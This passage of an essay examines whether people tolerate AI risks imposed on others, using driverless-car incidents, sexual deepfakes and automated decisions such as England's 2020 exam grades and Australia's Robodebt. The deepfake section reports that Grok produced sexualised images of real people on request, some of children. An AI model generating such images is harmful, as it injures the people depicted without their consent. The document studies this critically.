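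The public reacted strongly. In American Automobile Association polls cited by Shariff and colleagues, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in October 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018. People also threatened and attacked self-driving cars on the street. About 37,000 people died on American roads that year, and no other death received nearly as much attention.

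The poll asked about riding in self-driving cars, so it shows that a pedestrian's death made people more afraid to be passengers. It doesn't show that they were reacting to Herzberg's lack of choice. Shariff and colleagues also attribute the rise partly to fatal crashes involving Tesla's driving technology, which the people who died in those Teslas had chosen to use. The technology's novelty is enough to explain much of the attention these crashes received, and perhaps most of it.

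Five years later, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and the company paused its operations nationwide, as Techyes (2023) reported. Cruise had also allegedly withheld information about the dragging from the authorities, and a regulator who cannot trust a company's account of a crash has reason to stop its cars whoever the victim was.

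California's latest restriction on driverless cars was not prompted by an injury. Three Waymos drove into a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction on 5 November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions into construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes no estimate of the risk. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they may return to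 freeways.

Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market, although the order covered only California. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the company's second in the state in 2026.

On city streets, Waymo's cars have five to six times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and about 19 times fewer serious ones, which is better than the four- or fivefold improvement that people asked for in the surveys. This record did not prevent a ban, and it is not obvious that it should have, because the data do not cover freeways. The cars also all run the same software, so a mistake at one construction site is likely to happen again at the next.

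Road workers and police officers on foot were most obviously at risk from the cars, and they had not chosen that risk. But a Waymo that enters a closed lane at freeway speed can also kill its passengers. The ban protects both groups equally, so the department did not have to decide whose safety mattered more.

### The risk that human drivers already impose

Pedestrians have put up with human drivers for over a century, which is an objection to the idea that people will not tolerate imposed risk on the road. Around 100 people a day die on American roads, many of them on foot or in a car that somebody else hit, yet no state has banned human drivers from its freeways. In the table above, human drivers injure pedestrians about 13 times as often per mile as Waymo does.

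But people may put up with this risk without approving of it. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept human driving only if its death rate were about an eighth of what it actually is, yet they live with the current rate. Liu, Wang and Vincent suggest that people have to tolerate more risk than they find acceptable in order to keep the benefits of cars.

Human driving is also a risk that people impose on one another. In the British survey, 86 per cent had a driving licence, so most of those who imagined themselves as pedestrians also drive. They may tolerate the risk from other drivers in exchange for being able to drive themselves. A robotaxi company gives pedestrians nothing in return unless they ride in its cars or are safer because of them. This difference weakens the objection for adults who drive, but not for children or people who cannot drive, whom society still exposes to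 human drivers.

The objection therefore somewhat weakens the size claim. If people held imposed risks to a standard a thousand times stricter, the danger that drivers pose to pedestrians ought to have been a political emergency for decades. The objection weakens the direction claim much less, because people could object more to a pedestrian's death than to a passenger's while tolerating too many of both.

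Pedestrians did not choose to share the road with human drivers either, which weakens the common argument that people demand so much of self-driving cars because nobody asked the public's permission. When pedestrians want a computer to be four or five times as safe as a human driver, or to give them a little more time at a crossing, they are comparing two imposed risks. Trust may explain these demands better. Rafe and colleagues analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 American adults and sorted respondents into four groups by their views on AI, from ambivalent to extremely alarmed. The more alarmed groups were also more worried about dangerous driving in their communities. But whether people thought AI would drive better or worse than a human depended on how much they trusted it, not on how worried they were.

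## Sexual deepfakes and the people they depict

A woman whose photograph someone turns into a sexual deepfake has even less chance of avoiding the risk than a pedestrian near a driverless car. If people are less tolerant of risks that the victim did not choose, they should be very intolerant of this one, and in surveys most are. But some people view sexual deepfakes or would like to make them, and governments took years to outlaw them.

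### Who makes the images and who gains

Döring and Le (2026) distinguish deepfake pornography from AI-generated pornography that resembles no real person. In 2017 an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of well-known actresses. According to Pawelec (2025), by January 2025 people with no special skills could make a deepfake of anyone who had put pictures, video or recordings of themselves online.

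Most makers of sexual deepfakes are men, and in the Reddit discussions analysed in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* they mostly depicted women from their own social circles. Some want to demean or silence the woman, some want revenge, and others are curious. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, name money as one of the main motives.

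In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured who appears in these images on X. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed the roughly 50,000 in which it produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 likely cases. A human annotator then confirmed 1,526 in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had supplied one. The user wrote as if they were the person pictured in 57 of these, and about somebody else in the other 1,469 (96 per cent).

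About 81 per cent of the people depicted appeared feminine. Content creators and celebrities each made up about a quarter, and private individuals slightly less. The breakdown by public role is unreliable, though, because the model that assigned the roles was right only about half the time when the researchers checked it.

Keeping pictures offline doesn't reliably protect anyone, and an actress or a politician would have to give up her work to do it. Face-swapped videos can also have a second victim, the person whose body appears with somebody else's face. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ* draws attention to these people, most of whom are sex workers.

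### The Crest Advisory survey

In April 2025 the British research firm Crest Advisory surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police's chief scientific adviser. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) presented the results that November. About a quarter of respondents had no objection to people viewing, sharing, creating or selling a sexual deepfake without the depicted person's consent; 13 per cent saw nothing wrong with it and 12 per cent were neutral.

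Those percentages summarise answers to several scenarios. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a press release from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), gives the wording of one. Someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner and tells the partner about it, then shares it with others after an argument. Thirteen per cent of respondents thought this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and another 9 per cent were neutral. That is a surprisingly large minority, since the person seems to share the image out of spite.

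The 13 per cent found the act both legally and morally acceptable. The figure leaves out people who think the act is wrong but should stay legal, so it does not show how many of them there are. That view is common for other bad behaviour, such as adultery.

People who found these deepfakes acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to hold misogynistic views and to feel positive about AI. Six in ten respondents worried that somebody might make a deepfake of them, and women worried more than men. So the people most likely to bear the risk seem to object to it most. The direction claim would predict this, but self-interest explains it just as well, because men who might want to use the tools have little reason to fear them.

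Although 92 per cent agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, most thought other crimes, such as phone theft, do more harm to the victim. Victims do not choose either crime, so lack of choice cannot explain that ranking. Crest's review of earlier research found that the psychological effects of deepfake abuse can resemble those of sexual assault. The police chiefs suggest that the public underestimates the harm partly because the images do not seem "real". If so, some people may tolerate the images because they misjudge the damage, whatever they think about consent.

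The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Crest Advisory matched its sample to the population by gender, age, ethnicity and region, but warned in a submission to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that the study's design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population. The share of victims who said they went to the police also looks surprisingly high. According to LBC, 7 per cent of respondents said somebody had made a sexual deepfake of them, and 51 per cent of those said they had reported it to the police. Among people who report intimate-image abuse to Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, only 4 per cent also go to the police.

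The two groups are different, and the 51 per cent is only 52 people. But the difference is so large that some respondents may have misread the question or clicked through carelessly. Careless answers distort a result most when the true share is small, so they could also have inflated the 13 per cent who saw nothing wrong.

### Other surveys of adults and teenagers

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents considered deepfake pornography harmful, although many knew little about it. Overall, 2.2 per cent said they had been victims, less than a third of Crest's figure, and 1.8 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share it. Men were more likely than women to view, make or spread it, and considered it less deserving of criminal punishment. Men were also more likely to say they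 were victims, whereas most of the people in the Grok images were women. This may be because self-reports and image counts pick up different kinds of abuse, or because some respondents were unreliable. People in countries with specific laws against deepfake pornography still reported committing this abuse and being victims of it.

Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of US adults about several kinds of deepfake made without consent. Respondents judged the pornographic ones extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal sanctions for their creators. Labeling a pornographic video as fictional made no difference to how wrong they thought it was, though labels made a large difference for other deepfakes. Respondents judged non-sexual videos much less harshly if the person depicted was not doing something disreputable, such as taking illegal drugs.

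In all of these cases, somebody used a person's likeness without permission, yet the judgments differed greatly. Lack of consent alone is therefore not enough to produce strong condemnation. It seems to matter much more when the content is sexual or damages the person's reputation.

Labeling a sexual image as fake does not help much because the injury does not depend on fooling anyone. Viewers who know a picture is fake have still seen a sexual image of a classmate or colleague who never agreed to it. In *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024), McGlynn and Toparlak make a related case for punishing creation as well as sharing. They list reputational, professional and economic harm and a deep loss of trust among the risks, and argue that the absence of criminal penalties makes the practice seem normal.

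Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that deepfake nudes harm the person depicted. FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns* reports that one in eight respondents knew somebody who had been a target, and one in 17 had been a target themselves.

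Common Sense Media's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Two-thirds worried that someone might depict them in AI-generated sexual content, but nearly one in five had made such imagery or knew someone who had. Nearly two-thirds of that group said the images showed people they knew personally.

*It's still abuse* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), a larger study of adults, also found strong condemnation. Its 7,231 respondents in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States considered short scenarios. Their views varied with who the target was, how the target was related to the maker and what the maker did with the image, none of which changes whether the target had a choice.

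### When the depicted person consents

Testing the causal claim requires an experiment that changes only the victim's choice. Researchers have run several experiments and scenario studies on deepfakes, but they varied other things. In each study in the table, the depicted person had not consented to the sexual image. For example, Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) varied the victim's gender and race in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that somebody had made a deepfake of them.

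| Study | People | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Kugler and Pace | Representative sample of US adults | Sexual or other content, and whether a label called the video fictional |
| Brigham and colleagues | 315 in the US | What the video showed, who made it and why, and whether people created, shared or sought it |
| Eaton and colleagues | 1,925 in the US, UK and Australia | The victim's gender and race |
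| Henry and colleagues | 7,231 in the US, UK and Australia | The target, the relationship and the use of the image |

Lack of consent was the most common reason respondents in *Violation of my body* gave for finding a deepfake unacceptable. They also judged intimate partners less harshly than strangers, provided that the partner meant no harm. A partner needs consent as much as a stranger does, so people seem to be weighing trust and intention as well.

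An experiment that compared reactions to the same sexual image made with and without the consent of the woman it depicts would change the harm along with the choice. A broken leg is much the same injury whether it happens on a ski slope or at a pedestrian crossing. But a sexual image may not injure a woman at all if she commissioned it herself, unlike one that a colleague made behind her back.

Consenting to an image is also different from voluntarily taking a risk. Someone who sends a nude photograph to a partner takes some risk that the partner will share it, but does not consent to the sharing. A cleaner experiment would keep the abuse non-consensual in every version and vary whether the victim had knowingly taken a risk beforehand.

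In a follow-up study, Kugler and Pace compared deepfake pornography with revenge porn, in which somebody shares real intimate pictures without permission. The comparison roughly tests whether people care if the victim could have avoided the risk. Many victims of revenge porn took the original picture or let a partner take it, while the victim of a deepfake may never have posed for anything sexual. If this difference mattered greatly to people, they should judge deepfakes much more harshly. But participants judged the two equally harmful and the deepfakes only slightly more blameworthy.

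This is some evidence that choice has a small effect, but the comparison is imperfect. Revenge porn exposes a real body, which may make it seem worse and hide a larger effect of choice. Some of its victims also did not choose to share the pictures, which came from a hidden camera or a hacked phone.

### Watching and making in private

According to the published summaries of the Crest survey, 21 per cent had seen a sexual deepfake of someone they did not know and 14 per cent had seen one of someone they knew. These appear to be shares of the two-thirds of respondents who had seen, or might have seen, any deepfake. In its submission to Ofcom, Crest gives the counts as 243 and 160 people, or about 14 and 9 per cent of the full sample.

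Seeing an image is weak evidence of approving of it. More than half of the 243 had come across one on social media, where they may not have been looking for it. Seeing one on a pornography site is better evidence of deliberate viewing. Among people who had seen a sexual deepfake of a stranger, 41 per cent of the men and 17 per cent of the women had seen one on such a site.

Far fewer people make sexual deepfakes. In the Crest survey, 79 people (5 per cent) had made a deepfake of any kind, and about a third of them, roughly 27 people, had made a sexual one of somebody they knew. Another 51 had never made a deepfake but would like to make a sexual one of somebody they knew. These two groups make up between 4 and 5 per cent of the sample, but they could threaten many people because one maker can depict dozens of victims. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute survey of 1,403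 British adults, found that 8 per cent had used deepfake tools for any purpose and about 90 per cent were concerned about the spread of deepfakes.

Brigham and colleagues' respondents strongly opposed creating sexual deepfakes and opposed sharing them even more, but some found seeking them out more acceptable. Umbach and co-authors later studied people in three regions who make and view the images and concluded that viewing them seems to have become normal, according to PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. Women were far more likely to respond with empathy for the person depicted and disgust at the maker.

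Makers may also persuade themselves that nothing serious is happening. *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes* reports a survey of 213 heterosexual men in Australia, who rated how likely they would be to make sexual deepfakes in various situations. The men were more willing to depict a celebrity than somebody they knew. Those who tended to minimise or excuse the harm of sexual assault were more willing to make deepfakes, but a tendency to blame its victims did not predict willingness. If the men had been thinking mainly about whether the woman had brought the risk on herself, victim-blaming should have been the better predictor. The study is small and covers only hypothetical behaviour, but it suggests that people care more about how harmful they think the act is than about the victim's choice.

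None of this private behaviour shows how much risk people accept when others impose it on them. A man who watches a deepfake of an actress gets the benefit while she bears the harm. The images could persist simply because a minority enjoys them and the people depicted cannot stop them.

### How long the law took

By 2023, 48 American states had passed laws that dealt with intimate-image abuse in some form, according to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. Congress failed to pass one bill in 2023 and another in 2024 before the House of Representatives approved the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025. The Act became law on 19 May, almost eight years after the Reddit videos and four years after Kugler and Pace reported overwhelming support for criminal penalties. Anyone who judged public opinion by federal law alone in 2024 would have wrongly concluded that Americans tolerated sexual deepfakes, when most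 wanted them punished.

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove an image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim still has to find the image and request its removal, and many people may have seen it by then.

England and Wales went further by making it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, even if the maker never shares it. Parliament passed this in June 2025 as part of the Data (Use and Access) Act. Two months earlier, only 14 per cent of Crest's respondents knew what the law on deepfakes was, so few potential makers can have been thinking about it.

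Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the American law reduced sexual deepfake activity online. A week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, shut down when a service provider dropped it. They tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each, they used the volume of posts about other kinds of pornography to estimate how many deepfake posts there would have been without the law and the closure. Deepfake posting stayed at or above the estimate on all three sites, and they found no sign that anyone was taking images down.

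The study did not test the removal duty, which did not yet apply when the study ended because the Act gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Users who had lost MrDeepfakes may also have moved to the other sites, which would raise activity there even if the total fell. The study is better evidence that the criminal penalty did not deter people, at least in its first months.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal duty in May 2026 by sending warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. By September, the FTC had published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains how victims can complain about platforms that miss the 48-hour deadline.

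Platforms had been able to act faster for copyright holders. In a 2024 audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, X quickly removed intimate images that Qiwei and colleagues reported as breaches of copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none that they reported as non-consensual nudity. In a survey of Americans described in Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*, 81 per cent agreed that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes just as they would remove copyrighted music.

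Bans on the tools themselves raise free speech objections. Minnesota passed a law against "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI, the company that makes Grok, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the apps are terrible and people should shun them, but that the law is so broad it is clearly unconstitutional. People can hold that view without tolerating the images. They accept some imposed risk because the rule that would prevent it might also suppress legitimate expression.

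### The dispute over Grok

In December 2025, xAI enabled Grok to edit images on X. Users could ask for a sexual deepfake in a public reply, and Grok would post it in the same conversation. Previously, people had to find a suitable tool to make one and then post it somewhere else. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images in the weeks after the change, including some of children.

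In early January, X's Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That put the responsibility on users, although the company had chosen to offer the feature. Ofcom opened an investigation that month. The regulator can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission also opened a formal investigation in early 2026.

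The company moved image generation behind a paid tier and pledged to improve its safeguards. Fontana and colleagues cite Lefkowitz, who audited 43 incidents and argued that charging for the feature made money from it without dealing with the underlying risk. In their own data, which date from after the height of the scandal, about 3 per cent of image conversations still ended in a sexualised picture of a real person, with a peak of slightly above 6 per cent on the worst day. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform.

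The confirmed cases of abuse came from 839 users, about 4 per cent of those who had asked Grok for an image, and the nine most active were responsible for a fifth of the cases. X could therefore have prevented many of the cases in this sample by suspending nine accounts, with almost no effect on other users.

In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, nine months after the Grok case began, it gave an update on the case in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

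California took six days to ban Waymo from freeways after three of its cars entered a closed road and hurt nobody. Pedestrians and people depicted in sexual deepfakes are equally unable to refuse the risk, so the victims' lack of choice cannot explain why Waymo's regulator acted so much faster than those investigating X. Waymo needs the state's permission to put driverless cars on the road, and the state can withdraw it. X needed no permit to add an image editor to Grok, so regulators had to investigate after the harm had begun. The speed of official action is therefore a poor measure of public tolerance, because it mostly reflects each regulator's powers.

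### Why there is no thousandfold ratio

A ratio like Starr's compares the risk to users with the risk to third parties. It cannot be calculated for sexual deepfakes because people who make them of others do not expose themselves to a similar injury. They might face prosecution or disgrace, but those are penalties for the act and cannot be used as an accident rate.

The risk to depicted people has no agreed denominator either. The 1,469 cases in which Grok users sexualised somebody else amount to 1 in 34 of the image conversations that the researchers analysed, but about 1 in 1,400 of all the Grok conversations they collected, a rate about 40 times lower. Both denominators count conversations rather than people at risk. Surveys do count people, but 2.2 per cent of respondents in one and 7 per cent in another said they were victims, and neither figure can include victims who never found out.

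The closest voluntary risk is probably sending an intimate picture to a partner. Comparing how often such pictures leak with how often people become the subject of a deepfake would give a ratio between two risks that the public does not accept, since Kugler and Pace's participants condemned both kinds of abuse.

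## Automated decisions and the people they are made about

Some people never learn that an automated system was involved in a decision about them, so they don't know there is a system to object to. A job applicant rejected by software usually gets an email that would read the same if a person had made the decision. By contrast, a woman who appears in a sexual deepfake may eventually come across the picture.

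### From the software company to the applicant

A job applicant normally has no dealings with the company that makes the screening software. The company sells it to an employer, who uses it to rank the CVs submitted through an ordinary application form, and a recruiter reads the ones at the top. Lenders similarly buy credit scores that agencies compile from people's past bills and loans. Benefit agencies compare claims with tax records. Some police forces use software to estimate who is likely to commit a crime, and the people it assesses may not have applied for anything.

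Deployers have little reason to mention the software, and they can truthfully say that a human decided if a recruiter makes the final choice. Laws that require notice don't always produce it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools and to tell candidates about them. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Employers judge for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is breaking it.

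Many people have not heard of these uses. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 Americans in December 2022, 61 per cent had heard nothing about employers using AI in hiring. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 93 per cent had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 per cent had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

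### Forty-eight uses, chosen and imposed

Surveys can get around this ignorance by describing a use and then asking for an opinion. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,421 people in Germany, Spain, France and the United States this way for *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* Each respondent read descriptions of four uses of AI, drawn at random from a list of 48. For each use, they rated the risk to 13 rights and values, such as "your access to a fair trial", from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme). They also said whether the system should be banned, regulated in some other way or left alone.

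Lima and colleagues sorted the uses by their legal category under the EU's AI Act rather than by whether anyone had a choice, but the two overlap a good deal. Most uses the Act treats as minimal risk are tools people pick for themselves, while most of the others are systems that an organisation or government applies to someone else. The table gives the share of respondents who wanted a ban or any regulation, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

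| Category in the AI Act | Typical uses | Wanted a ban | Wanted a ban or other regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk (12 uses) | Summarising books, recommending music, helping programmers | 8.5% | 89.4% |
| High risk (26 uses) | Evaluating job applicants, dismissing employees, scoring credit, examining visa applications | 13.6% | 93.8% |
| Unacceptable risk (10 uses) | Inferring pupils' emotions in class, scoring people's social media to decide on financial help | 17.6% | 94.6% |

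People judge the imposed uses only slightly worse. Support for a ban is five percentage points higher in the second row than in the first, and the average ratings of risk differ by less than half a point. Cohen's *d*, a standard measure, divides such a difference by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Between the minimal-risk and high-risk uses, *d* was 0.39 for the risk to equal treatment and 0.31 for the risk to finding work. It was only 0.14 for the protection of personal data, which could be due to chance.

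Even this small difference may have nothing to do with choice, because losing a job is worse than getting a bad book summary. Like the German surveys by Brauner and colleagues, this one had no question about whether the affected person could refuse.

The answers also vary suspiciously little between uses. Almost nine in ten respondents wanted to regulate software that recommends music or summarises books, and support for a ban was not much above a quarter for any use on the list. It was highest for altering a face in a political advertisement to influence voters and for guessing people's politics from their appearance and behaviour. Lima and colleagues suggest that respondents imagined several applications behind each one-line description and answered cautiously. If so, the survey understates how much people's opinions differ between specific systems.

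### Reasons for accepting or rejecting a use

In a smaller American study, *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) showed 197 people either five jobs that AI might take over or five health tools for personal use. Respondents said whether each one should exist and whether they would use it, gave their reasons, and described what would change their minds. Six of the ten uses appear below, with percentages calculated from the published averages.

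| Use of AI | Who would normally choose it | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer who decides eligibility for benefits | A government agency | 58% | 61% |
| Primary school teacher | A school | 38% | 43% |
| Telemarketer | The company making the calls | 63% | 46% |
| Lawyer | The client | 52% | 56% |
| Medical advice before seeing a doctor | The patient | 67% | 62% |
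| Nutrition planner | The user | 93% | 85% |

The scores only partly fit the idea that choice matters most, which would put the first three rows clearly below the last three. The health tools do score well, but a lawyer, whom the client can decline to hire, scored slightly lower than a benefits interviewer, whom the claimant cannot avoid. All five health tools were for people to use on themselves, yet support for developing them ranged from 93 per cent for the nutrition planner to 67 per cent for medical advice. The most obvious explanation is that bad medical advice can do more damage than a bad nutrition plan.

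In their answers about the benefits interviewer, 66 per cent of respondents appealed to fairness. One person supported it because it might be less biased than a human. Another would accept it if it only read and screened applications and someone else made the decisions. People who objected to a use on principle were less likely to accept it than people who weighed costs against benefits. Those who objected cited principles such as the need for human contact and the importance of sympathy.

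Consent is not among the reasons that Mun and colleagues counted, but this is limited evidence that it didn't matter to respondents. The researchers had a language model sort the answers into categories chosen beforehand, such as care, fairness, how well the system works and its effect on society. An answer like "I never agreed to this" would have been put in one of those categories. They also asked whether people would "use" the benefits interviewer, although claimants, unlike customers, cannot go elsewhere.

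Pew's 2022 survey found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and only 7 per cent favoured it. For letting AI review applications, 41 per cent were opposed and 28 per cent in favour. Applicants have no more power to refuse an AI review than an AI decision, so voluntariness does not explain the 30-point difference in opposition, which presumably comes from the loss of a human who has the last word. Two-thirds said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions, but few of them could act on that preference if the employer did not tell them it used AI.

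In a Pew survey of 5,410 Americans in August 2024, 55 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, as did 57 per cent of a separate sample of AI experts. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, analysed answers collected from 7,855 people in ten European countries in November 2019. Choosing from a list of things the use of AI could lead to, 39 per cent were concerned about situations with "nobody to complain to", and 44 per cent about discrimination in decisions such as recruitment and credit. The items the paper analysed did not include being unable to refuse.

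### Experiments on control and outcome

A proper test would let some people opt out of an automated decision and give others no such choice. The closest experiments study outcome control, which means letting people change the result an algorithm proposes. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a research review, reports that people thought an algorithm was fairer when they had this control. But people who can change a result may like the algorithm more because they get a better result, and changing a result is different from opting out of the automated decision.

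Other experiments replace the algorithm with a human or add one to supervise it, and their findings conflict. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, students in one study thought an algorithm fairer than humans at deciding university admissions, while other studies found no difference. People preferred humans for tasks that seem to need intuition. In one experiment, human oversight made an algorithm seem fairer, but not as fair as a purely human decision. In another, people thought a combination of human and algorithm was fairest for complex decisions. These experiments do not isolate the effect of choice, because an applicant cannot refuse a human recruiter either, just as a pedestrian cannot refuse a human driver.

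People's views of an automated decision depend heavily on whether it favors them. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), researchers told online workers that an algorithm had decided whether they qualified for "Master" status, which gives access to more work. They told workers at random that they had passed or failed. They also varied how biased the algorithm was said to be, how much people knew about how it was built, and whether a human considered its decisions case by case. Workers who passed thought the algorithm fairer than those who failed, and this effect was larger than the effect of describing the algorithm as heavily biased against some groups. Neither group could decline the algorithm, so a good outcome made an imposed decision much easier to accept.

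Courts are the extreme case, because a defendant cannot choose another one. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) asked 793 Swiss students whether AI should be allowed to judge criminal cases. Their answers depended on whether the system applied rules consistently to everyone and whether it could understand what people feel. Students who cared most about social contact and solidarity gave empathy more weight.

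For *Revisiting the interplay of risks, expected benefits, and ethical implications of AI*, Rahman, Babiker and colleagues surveyed 639 adults in Britain and the Arab Gulf states about four AI systems that differed in how automated they were and how serious a failure would be. People who saw more risk had more ethical concerns, but the concerns were milder among those who also expected the system to do good. When a failure would be serious, expected benefits also weakened the link between perceived risk and ethical concern.

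None of these experiments puts some people in the recruiter's position and others in the applicant's, although that would be easy to do. Much of the research on accepting AI treats everyone as a potential user. The best substitute is to compare people who are more and less likely to have a decision go against them. In the American study by Mun and colleagues, people who often experienced discrimination were about 18 percentage points less likely than others to want AI to take over the five jobs. Women and others who did not identify as men were about 24 points less likely than men. The sample is too small to estimate these differences precisely. These people may expect the decisions to go against them, or they may simply trust institutions less.

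People also seem to care more about accuracy than about having a human involved. Lima and colleagues had respondents rate the importance of ten legal requirements from 0 to 6. Respondents rated accuracy, robustness and safety highest, at 4.58, and human oversight lowest, at 4.05, though the difference is small and every requirement scored above the midpoint.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. For A-levels, the exams that decide university places in England, teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then applied a statistical model that took the school's recent grades in the subject, adjusted them for how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking. A pupil ranked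 tenth in a class of 20 got roughly the grade that the school's tenth-best pupil in that subject usually got.

Teachers' estimated grades stood unchanged in classes of five or fewer but had no effect on the final grade in classes of more than 15. Small classes are more common in private schools, so private school pupils were more likely to keep the grades their teachers had given them.

Pupils got their results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, or roughly 280,000, and raised about 2 per cent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but more than 3 per cent of all grades fell by two or more. Protesters gathered in London within days. On 17 August, the government let every pupil have the teacher's grade if it was higher.

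Nobody can know the true error rate of Ofqual's model, because nobody sat the exams. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019, for which it had real grades, the model got the exact grade wrong for roughly four in ten entries in many subjects. Some of the 280,000 reductions to teachers' grades were probably right, since teachers had been generous. They gave about 38 per cent of entries an A or better, compared with about 25 per cent in the previous year's exams. But the model tied the grades of pupils at weak schools to their predecessors' results, however well those pupils might have done.

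### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency used a much simpler calculation and took years to stop. From 2016 it compared the earnings claimants had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed, the agency divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads that income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. The claimant truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but now seems to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. The agency asked such people to explain the difference. Those who did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, often ended up with a debt.

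The agency had previously looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. Under the scheme, which became known as Robodebt, it sent out about that many letters a week. Early in 2017, officials acknowledged that around one in five people who got a letter owed nothing. That figure made the scheme look more accurate than it was, because it counted debts as correct when people paid them without being able to prove they owed nothing.

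Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not rely on it. The agency dropped that debt but kept averaging. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, more than three years after the scheme began in full and shortly before the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

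In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the families of people who killed themselves after getting debt notices.

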